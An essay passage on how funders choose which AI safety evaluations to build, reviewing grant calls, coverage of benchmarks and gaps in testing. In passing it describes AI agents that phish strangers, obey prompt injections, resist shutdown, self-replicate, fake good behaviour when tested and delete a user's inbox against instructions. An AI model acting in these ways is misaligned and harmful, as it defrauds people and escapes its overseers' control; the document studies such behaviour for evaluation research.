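# How funders should choose which AI safety evaluations get built

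## Who pays for AI safety evaluations and how they choose now

An AI safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or tends to do it. AI companies run many of these tests on their own models before release. Foundations, governments and AI companies also pay university groups, non-profits and small firms to build tests, which AI companies and government institutes then use. Funders mostly award this money through open calls. A funder sets a scope and a deadline, applicants propose their own projects, and a group of experts reads the proposals and chooses which to fund.

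### The terms, and a test for one kind of fraud

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, uses "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring what a system does, including the tasks, the conditions under which the system attempts them, the grading and the reporting. A benchmark is narrower, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Two teams can run the same benchmark but carry out quite different evaluations if one gives the model a web browser and a day of computing time and the other gives it neither.

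A good safety test is based on a threat model, a specific description of how an AI system could cause harm, including who or what acts, the steps involved, and the result. In email fraud, for example, someone with no technical skill tells an AI agent (a language model connected to tools such as a browser, so that it can act over many steps) to get into a stranger's university account. The agent looks the stranger up online, writes a message that seems to come from the university's computing service, and creates a copy of the login page. The stranger enters their password on that page, which gives the fraudster access to the account.

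A test of this threat model would give an agent the same instruction and a consenting target, then record how far it gets. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks describes a similar exercise by Kinniment and colleagues, in which an agent built on GPT-4 tried to phish a volunteer. The agent researched the target and wrote a reasonable email, but its web page looked unconvincing. The researchers graded tasks as complete, partially complete or incomplete.

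Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, and Open Philanthropy explains it with the example of an interview that asks people how satisfied they are with their lives. An unhappy person who wants to look content may give a high score. In the fraud case, a multiple-choice quiz about phishing would be easy to write and mark, but a model might do well on it without being able to deceive anybody. The exercise with the volunteer is much better, though a volunteer who expects a trick may not react as a distracted stranger would.

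Tests also become less useful as AI systems improve. A test is saturated when leading systems score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. GPQA Diamond, a set of unpublished PhD-level science questions, approached saturation quickly. Coefficient Giving noted in early 2025 that the best AI model had scored 56%, below the 69.7% scored by experts with PhDs, until OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%. Scores were rising even on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the funder gave as an example of a suitably challenging benchmark. Leading models scored under 2% when it came out, and o3 scored 25%.

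### What hangs on the choice

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the evidence on AI risk by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about model releases partly on benchmarks and evaluations. Their example is from 2025, when several AI companies added safeguards to new models before release because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

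Many governance proposals would tie decisions even more closely to tests. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer agrees in advance to take some step, such as pausing the training of more powerful models, if its system passes a stated capability threshold. These commitments are attractive because people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can sign the same one. But a commitment only works if someone can measure whether the system has passed the threshold, and Coefficient Giving said in its 2025 call that evaluation was not mature enough for that.

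In a comment on Open Philanthropy's announcement of that call, one reader objected that no decision-relevant conclusion could follow from tests like Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, and that the companies' safety frameworks were "safety-washing" anyway. The announcement's author conceded that such tests are imperfect proxies, don't tell anyone exactly what to do, and need to become harder and more robust before anyone can rely on them. But the author added that people already use them as inputs to company policies and governance proposals.

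The author seems to be right about use, given what Bengio and colleagues report about release decisions. The objection is stronger when applied to quality. If decision-makers will consult whatever tests exist, a weak test can mislead them, and next year's tests depend a good deal on what funders pay for this year. Missing tests can mislead them too, because a threat that nobody paid to test for leaves no findings in the record, just like one that somebody tested for and found absent. Bengio and colleagues warn about red-teaming (the practice of having people attack a system to find its weaknesses) that failing to find a risk does not show the risk is low.

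### Open Philanthropy's two calls

Open Philanthropy opened its call for agent benchmarks in November 2023. It complained that most existing benchmarks tested chatbots on self-contained questions. Of the few that tested agents, some used video games or text adventures, whose connection to the real world is debatable, and most of the others used small tasks such as finding a piece of information on the web. A perfect score on such tasks would not show how close an agent was to doing serious damage or replacing a profession.

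The funder expected to make grants of $300,000 to $3 million, lasting six months to two years, and closed the call in July 2024 after funding $25 million. Open Philanthropy's *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* lists one of the awards, $2,077,350 for a test of agents' skill in cyber operations. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* (2025) lists a smaller one, $265,000 over two years, which is slightly under the stated minimum.

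Open Philanthropy gave priority to what it called the "three Cs". The first was construct validity, for which it preferred tasks that come up in a real profession or in causing real harm. The second was that tasks should be consequential. The hardest ones should take a typical expert a few hours or more, and success at them should persuade a sceptic that something important had changed. The third was a continuous scale, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved and give some warning.

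The call was unusually explicit about the trade-offs it allowed. A benchmark could be expensive to run, need human graders, give different results on different runs and contain only ten or twenty tasks, compared with 812 in WebArena, a similar existing benchmark. Applicants therefore knew which quality to favor when two conflicted, and few later calls give as much guidance.

Open Philanthropy set a scope that excluded several kinds of proposal before review, regardless of their quality. It ruled out tests of whether a model reliably refuses harmful requests, tests of models' values or fairness, and broader studies of real-world impact such as randomised trials. It excluded refusal tests because it wanted to know how competently agents act when they do not refuse.

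The second call opened in early 2025 and closed on 1 April, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It covered new benchmarks, the science of evaluation, and outside evaluators' access to models. Coefficient Giving now set five requirements for benchmarks. A benchmark had to bear on a plausible threat model for a global catastrophic risk, such as a threat to billions of lives. It had to test agents. It needed construct validity, and the funder preferred tasks that are bottlenecks in the threat model, so it would favor a test of the hard step in a cyberattack over a test of hacking in general, and either of those over a test of coding. It had to be difficult enough to resist saturation, which the funder thought would probably mean tasks that take world-class experts days. Finally, the team had to follow good scientific practice, for example by keeping some tasks private so that models could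 not learn the answers in training.

In a little over a year, the bar for difficulty had risen from hours of work for a typical expert to days of work for a world-class expert.

The funder also named the capabilities it most wanted tests for:

- AI research and development, both because automating it could speed up AI progress beyond society's ability to respond and because it may give early warning of similar skill in other sciences
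- rapid adaptation to new adversarial environments, where an agent has to work out a winning strategy against opponents without special preparation
- capabilities for undermining human oversight, such as scheming, persuasion, and awareness of its own situation
- cyberoffence, preferably covering every stage of an attack and scored against what particular kinds of attacker can do

Applicants could propose evaluating a capability that wasn't on the list, but they had to provide a specific threat model showing that the capability was necessary for a catastrophe.

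Applicants first filled in an expression of interest, which Coefficient Giving suggested should take no more than an hour. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, which was two to six hours' work for a team with a settled plan. Those who passed that stage met a grant investigator, with whom they could still change the project and settle the budget. Most applicants rejected at the first stage could expect no feedback. Coefficient Giving did not state in the call how many people would read each proposal, whether they would score it and on what scale, or how much each criterion counted. The process looks more like an investor's than a research council's, because a small staff forms a view, consults outsiders where it needs to, and negotiates.

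### Companies as buyers of tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began paying for outside tests in 2024, saying that demand for good safety evaluations was outrunning supply. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* gave top priority to tests for the AI Safety Levels in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which attaches safety and security requirements to models with particular capabilities. The company wanted these tests to cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; model autonomy; other national security risks; social manipulation; and misalignment, in which a model acquires dangerous goals of its own. It also invited proposals on harder science questions, languages other than English, societal effects and tools for building tests.

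Anthropic published ten principles of a good evaluation. Some are practical, such as writing one to five questions and reading a model's responses before writing a thousand. The last is in effect a test of construct validity: if a model scored highly, experts should believe that it could cause a major incident. Anthropic added that evaluations had usually failed this test, because when models did score highly, the experts tended to realise that the result was not enough to worry them.

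Anthropic's own team reviews submissions as they arrive, and successful applicants work with the company's specialists to refine the test. The company gave no budget, scoring method or list of awards when it announced the scheme. Because review is rolling, the reviewer has to compare each proposal with a remembered standard or with what might arrive next month. A round with a deadline would let the reviewer compare all the candidates at once. Anthropic is also buying tests of its own product. This need not corrupt the tests, and the company has an obvious use for accurate ones, but it means the company's own policy shapes which threats take priority.

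A pooled fund partly separates those who pay for evaluations from those who choose them. The AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023 and holds a little over $10 million, according to *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The money came from the Forum's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropies. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first, and the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

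The AI Safety Fund issued its call on AI agents in December 2024, with a deadline of 31 January 2025, and offered up to $500,000 for projects of a year or less. *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) listed eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance to the most advanced models, a plan for peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. The fund published no weights, so applicants could not tell whether a strong plan for open release would make up for a weak timeline. The criteria did not include construct validity. A reviewer might well consider it under impact, but the list did not require applicants to argue that their evaluation would measure what it claimed to.

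The results came in December 2025, more than ten months after the deadline. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, who share more than $5 million. They were chosen from over 100 proposals to this call and to others on biosecurity, cybersecurity and synthetic content. The Forum calls the review "rigorous" but does not describe it further. Several of the awards clearly fund evaluations, such as SecureBio's tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. Others fund different work, such as a detector the California Institute of Technology is building for biological threats that mimic natural proteins. Ten months is a long wait because benchmarks saturate quickly, although the change of management may account for part of the delay.

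### The British government's programmes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has disclosed more about its selection procedure than most funders. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* describes how the Systemic Safety Grants worked. Universities, businesses and non-profits submitted over 300 applications. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the assessment, and more than 150 external reviewers narrowed the applications to 82. An expert panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then judged these on merit and potential impact. The institute made the final selection of 20 projects, each worth up to £200,000.

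At most one application in 15 won a grant, and three in four shortlisted proposals failed. The last cut, from 82 to 20, is the least visible. In its announcement, the institute did not explain how far it followed the panel's judgement or what else it weighed. It called the result a "portfolio" and pointed to the range of subjects, which suggests that somebody looked at the 20 as a group, but it did not state a rule for trading variety against merit.

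Few of the 20 are evaluations in the strict sense. King's College London is evaluating how systems of AI agents cooperate, and an Oxford project on agents that control operating systems includes evaluations. Most of the rest concern topics such as workplaces, disinformation and incident investigation, so tests of AI systems competed for places with very different kinds of research.

The institute's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, works more like the Open Philanthropy calls. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the fund awards £50,000 to £200,000 per project and takes applications in two stages. Shortlisted applicants spend about two weeks improving the full proposal with a research sponsor from the institute, and a decision follows within four weeks. *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reports more than a hundred applications in the first three months. Help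 from a sponsor probably improves the projects, but it also makes it harder for assessors to judge the applicants' idea separately from the sponsor's contribution.

The Alignment Project is the best recent example of how large such rounds can become, though it funds alignment research in general (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) and evaluations only incidentally. UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 received grants, with £27 million available from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. The programme has since closed to applications. The institute's *The Alignment Project* said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants.

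### Calls in 2026

Newer funders examine validity more closely. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, accepted proposals for its Science of Trustworthy AI programme until 17 May 2026, in one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more. Staff and external reviewers judge proposals "holistically" on fit with the research agenda, rigour, potential impact, feasibility, team and cost-effectiveness. Schmidt Sciences' list of common reasons for failure includes proposing a benchmark or evaluation without a credible argument for its validity, including whether it would hold up once developers start optimising against it. Presumably no formula combines the six criteria, so reviewers are free to recognise an unusual but important project, but outsiders can't check why one proposal beat another.

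One of the smaller grant programs comes from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), it offered up to $50,000 in credits on its Tinker service for safety research on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The company judges proposals on relevance, feasibility, simplicity and, for evaluation projects, construct validity. It promised to finish its review within a week of the 25 September deadline but did not say who would review the proposals.

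The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on how AI agents deal with one another and with people, comes closest to judging a proposal by what other evaluations exist. Its *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* require applicants to explain why they want to build a new benchmark rather than extend an old one, and why AI progress will not quickly saturate it. The foundation was also planning its own suite of benchmarks for later in 2025, and told applicants it was unlikely to fund anything that heavily overlapped with the suite. The published criteria of the larger programmes hardly take other evaluations into account.

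### The funder's problem

These funders follow different procedures but face the same task. Each has a fixed budget *B* and a list of proposals with known costs, and must choose a set *S* that costs no more than *B* in total and has the largest possible value, *V*(*S*). Among funders that have disclosed how many proposals they received and how many grants they made, proposals outnumber grants by at least nine to one. The funder relies on reviewers' judgements of each proposal, often given as scores. Reviewers make these judgements before the test exists, and they may disagree with one another.

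If scores were exact, grants were all the same size, and the value of a set of grants were the sum of their individual values, a funder could rank the proposals and fund them from the top until it reached the funding line, where the money runs out. But scores contain error, and with hundreds of applicants, the proposals just above the line may differ from those just below it by less than that error.

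A proposal's value depends on which projects the funder has already chosen, so the values of separate proposals can't simply be added. The relevant measure is the proposal's marginal value, *V*(*S* with the proposal) − *V*(*S*), where *S* is the set of projects already chosen. Suppose a funder can afford two tests. The two best proposals both measure whether an agent can run the email fraud described above, and the third, slightly weaker, measures whether an agent can mislead the people who supervise it. A funder who follows the ranking pays for two tests of fraud. The second may add little beyond a check on the first, while the other threat goes untested. Reviewers who read each proposal on its own would have had no reason to mark the second one down.

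## What existing evaluations cover and what they miss

To judge what a new evaluation would add, a funder needs to know which threats existing evaluations already test. Coverage is the share of threats on a chosen list that have at least one adequate evaluation. Measuring it involves choosing the list, collecting existing tests, deciding which threats each test addresses, and counting the threats covered. Three teams have reviewed published benchmarks this way since August 2025. One found no questions on several capabilities that could help AI systems escape human control, while another found six benchmarks on autonomy and control. These findings differ mainly because the teams collected different tests.

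### Building a coverage table

A funder can take its list of threats from published work. Bengio and colleagues describe eight emerging risks, from cyberattacks to effects on the labour market. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns the principles of the EU AI Act into commitments for developers. It names 13 capabilities and nine propensities (things a model tends to do). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) uses ten categories of risk from AI agents.

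If the list groups threats too broadly, gaps in testing may not show up in the table. Li and colleagues put fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation and help with biological weapons in one category, misuse. Four tests of fraud would fill that row even if nobody had tested whether agents help people make biological weapons, so a funder concerned about those weapons would need to give them a separate row.

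The next step is to mark which risks on the list each test covers. Li and colleagues gave a benchmark a primary mark for each risk its authors explicitly meant to test, and a secondary mark where some tasks merely touched on a risk. The table below uses their primary marks for four benchmarks and six of the categories. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks such as fraud. InjecAgent hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads while working for a user, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate an agent's tools, to test whether the agent makes damaging mistakes. RepliBench tests whether an agent could copy itself onto other computers.

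| Threat category | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | ToolEmu | RepliBench | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | ✓ | | | | 1 |
| Prompt injection | | ✓ | | | 1 |
| Tool misuse | | | ✓ | | 1 |
| Privacy | | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 |
| Autonomy and control | | | | ✓ | 1 |
| Robustness | | | | | 0 |

In this example, five of the six threat categories have at least one test. A category is covered only if at least one test addresses it adequately, so coverage, the share of categories that are covered, is at most five-sixths. Reviewers mostly count the categories that tests address, because they can read that off a paper. Establishing whether the tests are adequate is much harder.

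Privacy has the most tests here, though neither InjecAgent nor ToolEmu is mainly about it. The same is true of the full set Li and colleagues collected, where all six benchmarks with a primary mark for privacy also test something else.

Coding also takes judgement, so different people may code the same benchmark differently. The first author assigned the marks, and three language models then checked them for errors. In 99.1% of the cells, none of the models suggested a change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this figure probably overstates reliability, because the models could see the existing marks. A second person coding the benchmarks independently would have been a better check.

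### Which threats the benchmarks test

The most striking gaps appear in *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), which mapped 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the 22 capabilities and propensities in the EU Code. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions. The team then compared three language models' labels with the experts' and used the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

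On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions tested for the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. A question could count in more than one category. Only 31 questions concerned offensive cyber skills, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No question tested three capabilities that matter for loss of control: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research.

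These results depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Four of the six are mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 59% of the questions come from one, MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Prandi and colleagues counted nearly 89,000 MMLU questions as tests of hallucination, because a model that answers a factual question wrongly has stated something false. They left out coding benchmarks, which made them less likely to find anything on AI research. They also left out a SecureBio test, although they had found it in documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

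The team wanted to know whether the benchmarks that companies commonly cite would satisfy a regulator, and the selection is reasonable for that question. But "zero coverage" doesn't describe the whole field, because RepliBench and RE-Bench's AI research tasks already existed. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, lists other examples, including tests of hazardous knowledge and the realistic autonomous tasks of METR, an independent evaluator. It criticizes these evaluations because many are specific to one company or one capability, and nobody can combine their results into a single profile of a model.

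Li and colleagues searched specifically for benchmarks of agent safety and found 40, published between April 2023 and March 2026. Their primary marks give these counts:

| Category | Example of the risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | Agents collude, or pass errors to one another | 9 |
| Memory and state | An attacker plants false information in an agent's memory | 7 |
| Autonomy and control | An agent resists shutdown | 6 |
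| Privacy | An agent sends confidential data to the wrong person | 6 |
| Prompt injection | An agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page | 5 |
| Tool misuse | An agent deletes files by mistake | 5 |
| Misuse | An agent commits fraud for its user | 4 |
| Goal misalignment | An agent breaks rules to meet a target | 4 |
| Environment | A household robot causes an injury | 3 |
| Robustness | An agent behaves safely or unsafely depending on how someone words a request | 0 |

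The counts add up to 49 because some benchmarks have more than one primary mark. Seven benchmarks have a secondary mark for robustness, but none has a primary mark for it.

Control has six benchmarks here, though it had the least coverage in the review by Prandi and colleagues. The pattern reverses for reliability. Hallucination took up most of the questions in their review, but here harmful actions that follow from a hallucination fall under robustness, the only category with no benchmarks. Both results can be right, because exam questions show how often a chatbot says false things but can't show what an agent does when it acts on them.

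Li and colleagues exclude benchmarks that measure what agents can do without also measuring safety. That rule presumably excludes Cybench's hacking tasks and some of the work from Open Philanthropy's first call, which ruled out tests of refusal. A funder interested in dangerous capabilities would have to add the excluded tests before using the counts.

### How much a filled row is worth

Nine benchmarks test multi-agent systems, but their coverage may lack depth. All nine run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where agents can do no real damage, and restrict agents to a fixed set of tools. None tests how errors spread through a large system of agents in real use. Of the 40 benchmarks in the whole collection, 34 are sandboxed, and only five use real tools in sealed-off computers or run on live systems.

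Sandboxing is often the responsible choice, since nobody should test self-replication by releasing an agent onto the internet. But an agent may look safe in a simple environment only because it lacks the skill or tools to do harm. Li and colleagues argue that realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour, and compare the 50–86% unsafe rates in OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools, with the 23.9% failure rate in ToolEmu. This is weak evidence, because the benchmarks use different tasks and the ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent tested. Still, people would probably learn less from a tenth sandboxed test of collusion than from a first test in realistic conditions.

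Seven benchmarks cover memory, and the six dedicated to it all test attacks. None covers the ordinary fault in which an agent loses a safety instruction while summarising a long conversation to save space. Li and colleagues cite a user's report from February 2026 that an agent instructed to confirm before acting began rapidly deleting the user's inbox.

Other weaknesses affect every category. Twenty-four of the 40 benchmarks measure only unsafe behaviour, so they can't distinguish a safe model from one that refuses everything. A category can also look covered when its benchmarks are saturated, meaning that models already score near the maximum. *DeepSight* (2026), a safety-testing toolkit, gives results for 14 models on nine measures of frontier risk. The models averaged 96.7% on the measure for AI research and development and 95.0% on one for faking good behaviour during evaluations. *DeepSight*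 interprets these scores as a sign that current alignment techniques deal with these risks effectively, but easy tests would produce the same scores.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. If funders counted a threat as covered only when a test could rule it out, hardly any threat would count. It might be more useful for them to ask whether a test would probably detect the danger if it were there. A test can meet that standard without being enough to justify declaring a model safe.

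Li and colleagues also examined whether different benchmarks agree about which models are safest. They compared 12 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo (another test of prompt injection) and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. For *m* rankings of *n* models without ties,

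*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

*S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. When rankings agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones, so *S* is large. The result was *W* = 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), so there was no evidence that the rankings agreed.

However, the comparison had little power to detect agreement. One model could not complete AgentHarm, which left 11. With four rankings of 11 models, *W* would have to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. InjecAgent hardly ranked the models, because ten of the 11 scored 0.00 and the other scored 0.02, which is one successful attack in 50.

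There is also no strong reason to expect a model to score similarly on tests of different threats. GPT-5.4's score on AgentHarm was only 4% of the worst possible, but it failed almost completely on AgentDojo. It may be good at refusing harmful requests but bad at ignoring instructions hidden in an email.

The comparison between the two tests of prompt injection is more worrying. Nearly every attack in AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in InjecAgent did. Li and colleagues think the AgentDojo result is genuine because models ranked similarly across most of its simulated workplaces, but a scoring fault common to all the workplaces would produce the same pattern. Until someone explains the difference, a funder shouldn't assume that either benchmark accurately measures how vulnerable these models are, and a good second test of the same threat could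 be worth funding.

### Tests that outsiders cannot count

AI companies and government institutes run many tests that don't appear in any of these tables. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes tests of an Anthropic model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute looked for self-preservation and for signs that the model knew it was in a test. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive AI behaviour, looked for scheming and strategic deception. The evaluators could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text.

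Even when a company discloses a test, outsiders may not learn enough to classify it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that system cards, the documents companies publish alongside new models, often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. Governments are doing more testing. The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with government evaluation efforts and notes that a US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models.

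Reviews of company reporting only partly fill the gap. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published after release. It found that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse, and was declining for bias and environmental impact, while outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. The study excluded joint evaluation reports from the UK institute, METR and Apollo because subjects such as biosecurity were outside its scope. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for organising evaluation results, includes only what people can derive from the published record, and warns that its software may merge two distinct benchmarks or split one in two, which would distort a count of benchmarks.

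None of these reviews puts public, company and government tests of dangerous capabilities into one table. A foundation that finds no test listed for a capability may pay for one that a company already has, or may wrongly assume that a company has one. The UK AI Security Institute is probably better placed, since it tests models as well as awarding grants. Companies could help other funders by disclosing which threats they test for and roughly how, without releasing the tasks.

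A public test is still useful when a private one exists, because outsiders can't check a test they have never seen. The private test's evaluators may also have worked under conditions that make a dangerous capability easier to miss. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

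### Languages, regions and threats on no list

Coverage tables normally don't record the language of a test, so a risk tested only in English can be marked as covered for everyone. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on harmful requests from HarmBench, an English benchmark. Gaikwad used the original English and machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and had another AI model label the replies. None of the 75 English replies was unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 replies (9.3%) in the other languages.

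The experiment is small, and its 375 requests are the same 75 in five languages. They aren't independent, so the reported p-value of 0.0013 probably overstates the certainty. No native speakers checked the labels, and some replies labelled unsafe may reflect translation or labelling errors. Still, requests in all five languages produced unsafe replies where English requests produced none.

Regional differences go beyond translation. Li and colleagues find that agent benchmarks define harm in overwhelmingly Western and English-centred terms, and that none systematically tests how judgements of safety vary between cultures or legal systems. A funder could add the main languages and regions to its table, though this would quickly add many empty cells.

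The list of threats can itself be incomplete, sometimes on purpose. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to emerging risks, so it omits bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recognises that military uses of AI bring serious risks but does not examine them. A funder that borrowed either list would miss any gaps in those areas, because the table would have no rows for them.

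It is harder to allow for threats that nobody has thought of. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, classified 210 safety benchmarks by how they look for risks:

- 170 test known risks that the designers defined in advance, for example by giving a model a fixed set of prompts that tend to produce toxic language
- 33 search for new forms of known risks, for example by automatically varying the prompts that people use to get round a model's safeguards
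- 5 draw on problems that are well known elsewhere in machine learning but that safety testers neglect, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data
- 2 look for unforeseen behaviour

Yu and colleagues searched conference proceedings and preprints for papers in English and stopped coding when further batches revealed no new patterns, so they treat the numbers as indicative. The imbalance is also partly due to the format, since fixed tasks suit a risk that somebody has already described, and people who explore a model freely may never publish a benchmark. Funders cannot use these figures to identify which threats lack tests, since a benchmark on bias and one on bioweapons could both be among the 170.

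Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) include an explicit statement of which risks they leave out. For the rest, anyone building a coverage table has to work out the limits themselves. Funders could easily fix this by making such a statement a condition of every grant.

People disagree about how to find the missing threats. Gaikwad argues that automated testing searches a fixed list of harms more thoroughly but can't discover that the list is missing a category. Gaikwad compares this with cryptography, where academics judged systems by their mathematics for about two decades. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedures. Gaikwad concludes that funders should pay for evaluators from outside the developers' usual languages and countries.

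The examples in Yu and colleagues suggest that automation can do more than Gaikwad concedes. One of their two benchmarks for unforeseen behaviour used language models to write the tests and found failures its designers had not anticipated. But a model trained mostly on English text might miss a harm obvious to someone in Lagos, so the two approaches could well find different problems.

Engineers can also extend the list by studying how a whole organisation could fail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies methods from safety engineering to AI companies' internal use of their own models, and identifies hazards that capability evaluations don't cover. It does not rank them, because estimating their likelihood and severity would require incident records and other operating data that companies have not published. A funder could add these hazards to its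 table but would still have to decide which to test for first.

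## Why proposals crowd onto the same threats

A week before Open Philanthropy's second call for proposals closed on 1 April 2025, one of its grantmakers wrote in a post, *Evals projects I’d like to see*, that many strong proposals had come in for new benchmarks relevant to catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy wanted more work in two other areas covered by the call, which still had "lots of low-hanging fruit". One was third-party access, which means letting outside evaluators examine a company's models without weakening its security. The other was the science of evaluation, such as measuring how far a result depends on the prompts, tools and computing time that testers give a model.

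The grantmaker gave no numbers, was expressing personal views, and had an obvious reason to emphasize the gaps, since the post was meant to attract applications. The remark was also about kinds of work rather than threats, so the benchmark proposals may have covered a wide range of threats. Funders tend to announce how many proposals they received without breaking the total down by threat, so the evidence that proposals crowd onto particular threats comes mainly from the uneven coverage of published tests and from research into other sciences.

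### What funders ask for and what teams can build

Applicants tailor their proposals to what funders request. Open Philanthropy listed cyberoffence among the capabilities it wanted evaluated, so a team planning a cyberattack benchmark could skip most of the argument that an unlisted capability needed. The team could also send much the same proposal to Anthropic and the AI Safety Fund, which both asked for work on cybersecurity.

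But the 2025 call named access and the science of evaluation alongside benchmarks, and those areas still lacked proposals, probably in part because researchers already know how to produce a benchmark. They write tasks, choose a scoring rule, run some models and publish a table. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, counted 14,767 papers introducing or updating evaluation resources between January 2022 and August 2026, more than 260 a month. Work on access has no such template. For example, the grantmaker suggested a way for evaluators to verify which model they are testing without seeing its trained parameters. That takes expertise in cryptography or secure hardware, and probably some cooperation from an AI company.

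Some threats are also much easier than others to turn into a benchmark. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of construct validity, 81.3% of the benchmarks it covered used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, while only 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching compares an answer with a single correct one, so it suits a hacking task in which the agent has to find a hidden string of characters, but not a test of whether an agent can gradually win its supervisor's trust.

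Genetics is a good field for measuring how much convenience can affect what researchers study, because everybody agrees on the list of things to study. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of human genes to predict how many papers scientists had published on each one. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Fifteen features accounted for nearly all of the predictive accuracy, including the gene's length and the amount of its protein found in cells. Researchers had already suspected that all 15 affect how easily scientists can study a gene with traditional methods.

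Funding followed a similar pattern. A model based on these features and on earlier research into related genes in animals predicted spending by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for known links between genes and diseases alone. Scientists did give some weight to importance. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of medical importance, but they received 13 times the attention.

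Early choices about which genes to study also lasted. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015, even though better methods had since arrived. For 83% of the genes that had never been the subject of a full paper, databases already held information that could help researchers design an experiment. A later study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that understudied genes turn up in large experiments, but researchers drop them when they summarise and write up their results.

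The comparison with AI evaluations is loose. Nobody has a complete list of threats, and a test that was impractical two years ago may now be easy because an AI agent can build the simulated office or network it needs. Still, funders should be wary of assuming that a call for "innovative" work will correct the imbalance. Stoeger and colleagues found that NIH grants for exploratory and innovative research closely reproduced the imbalance in gene research, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the publications.

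### How a decent option stops the search

The streetlight effect is named after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that even people who reason correctly can end up doing the same.

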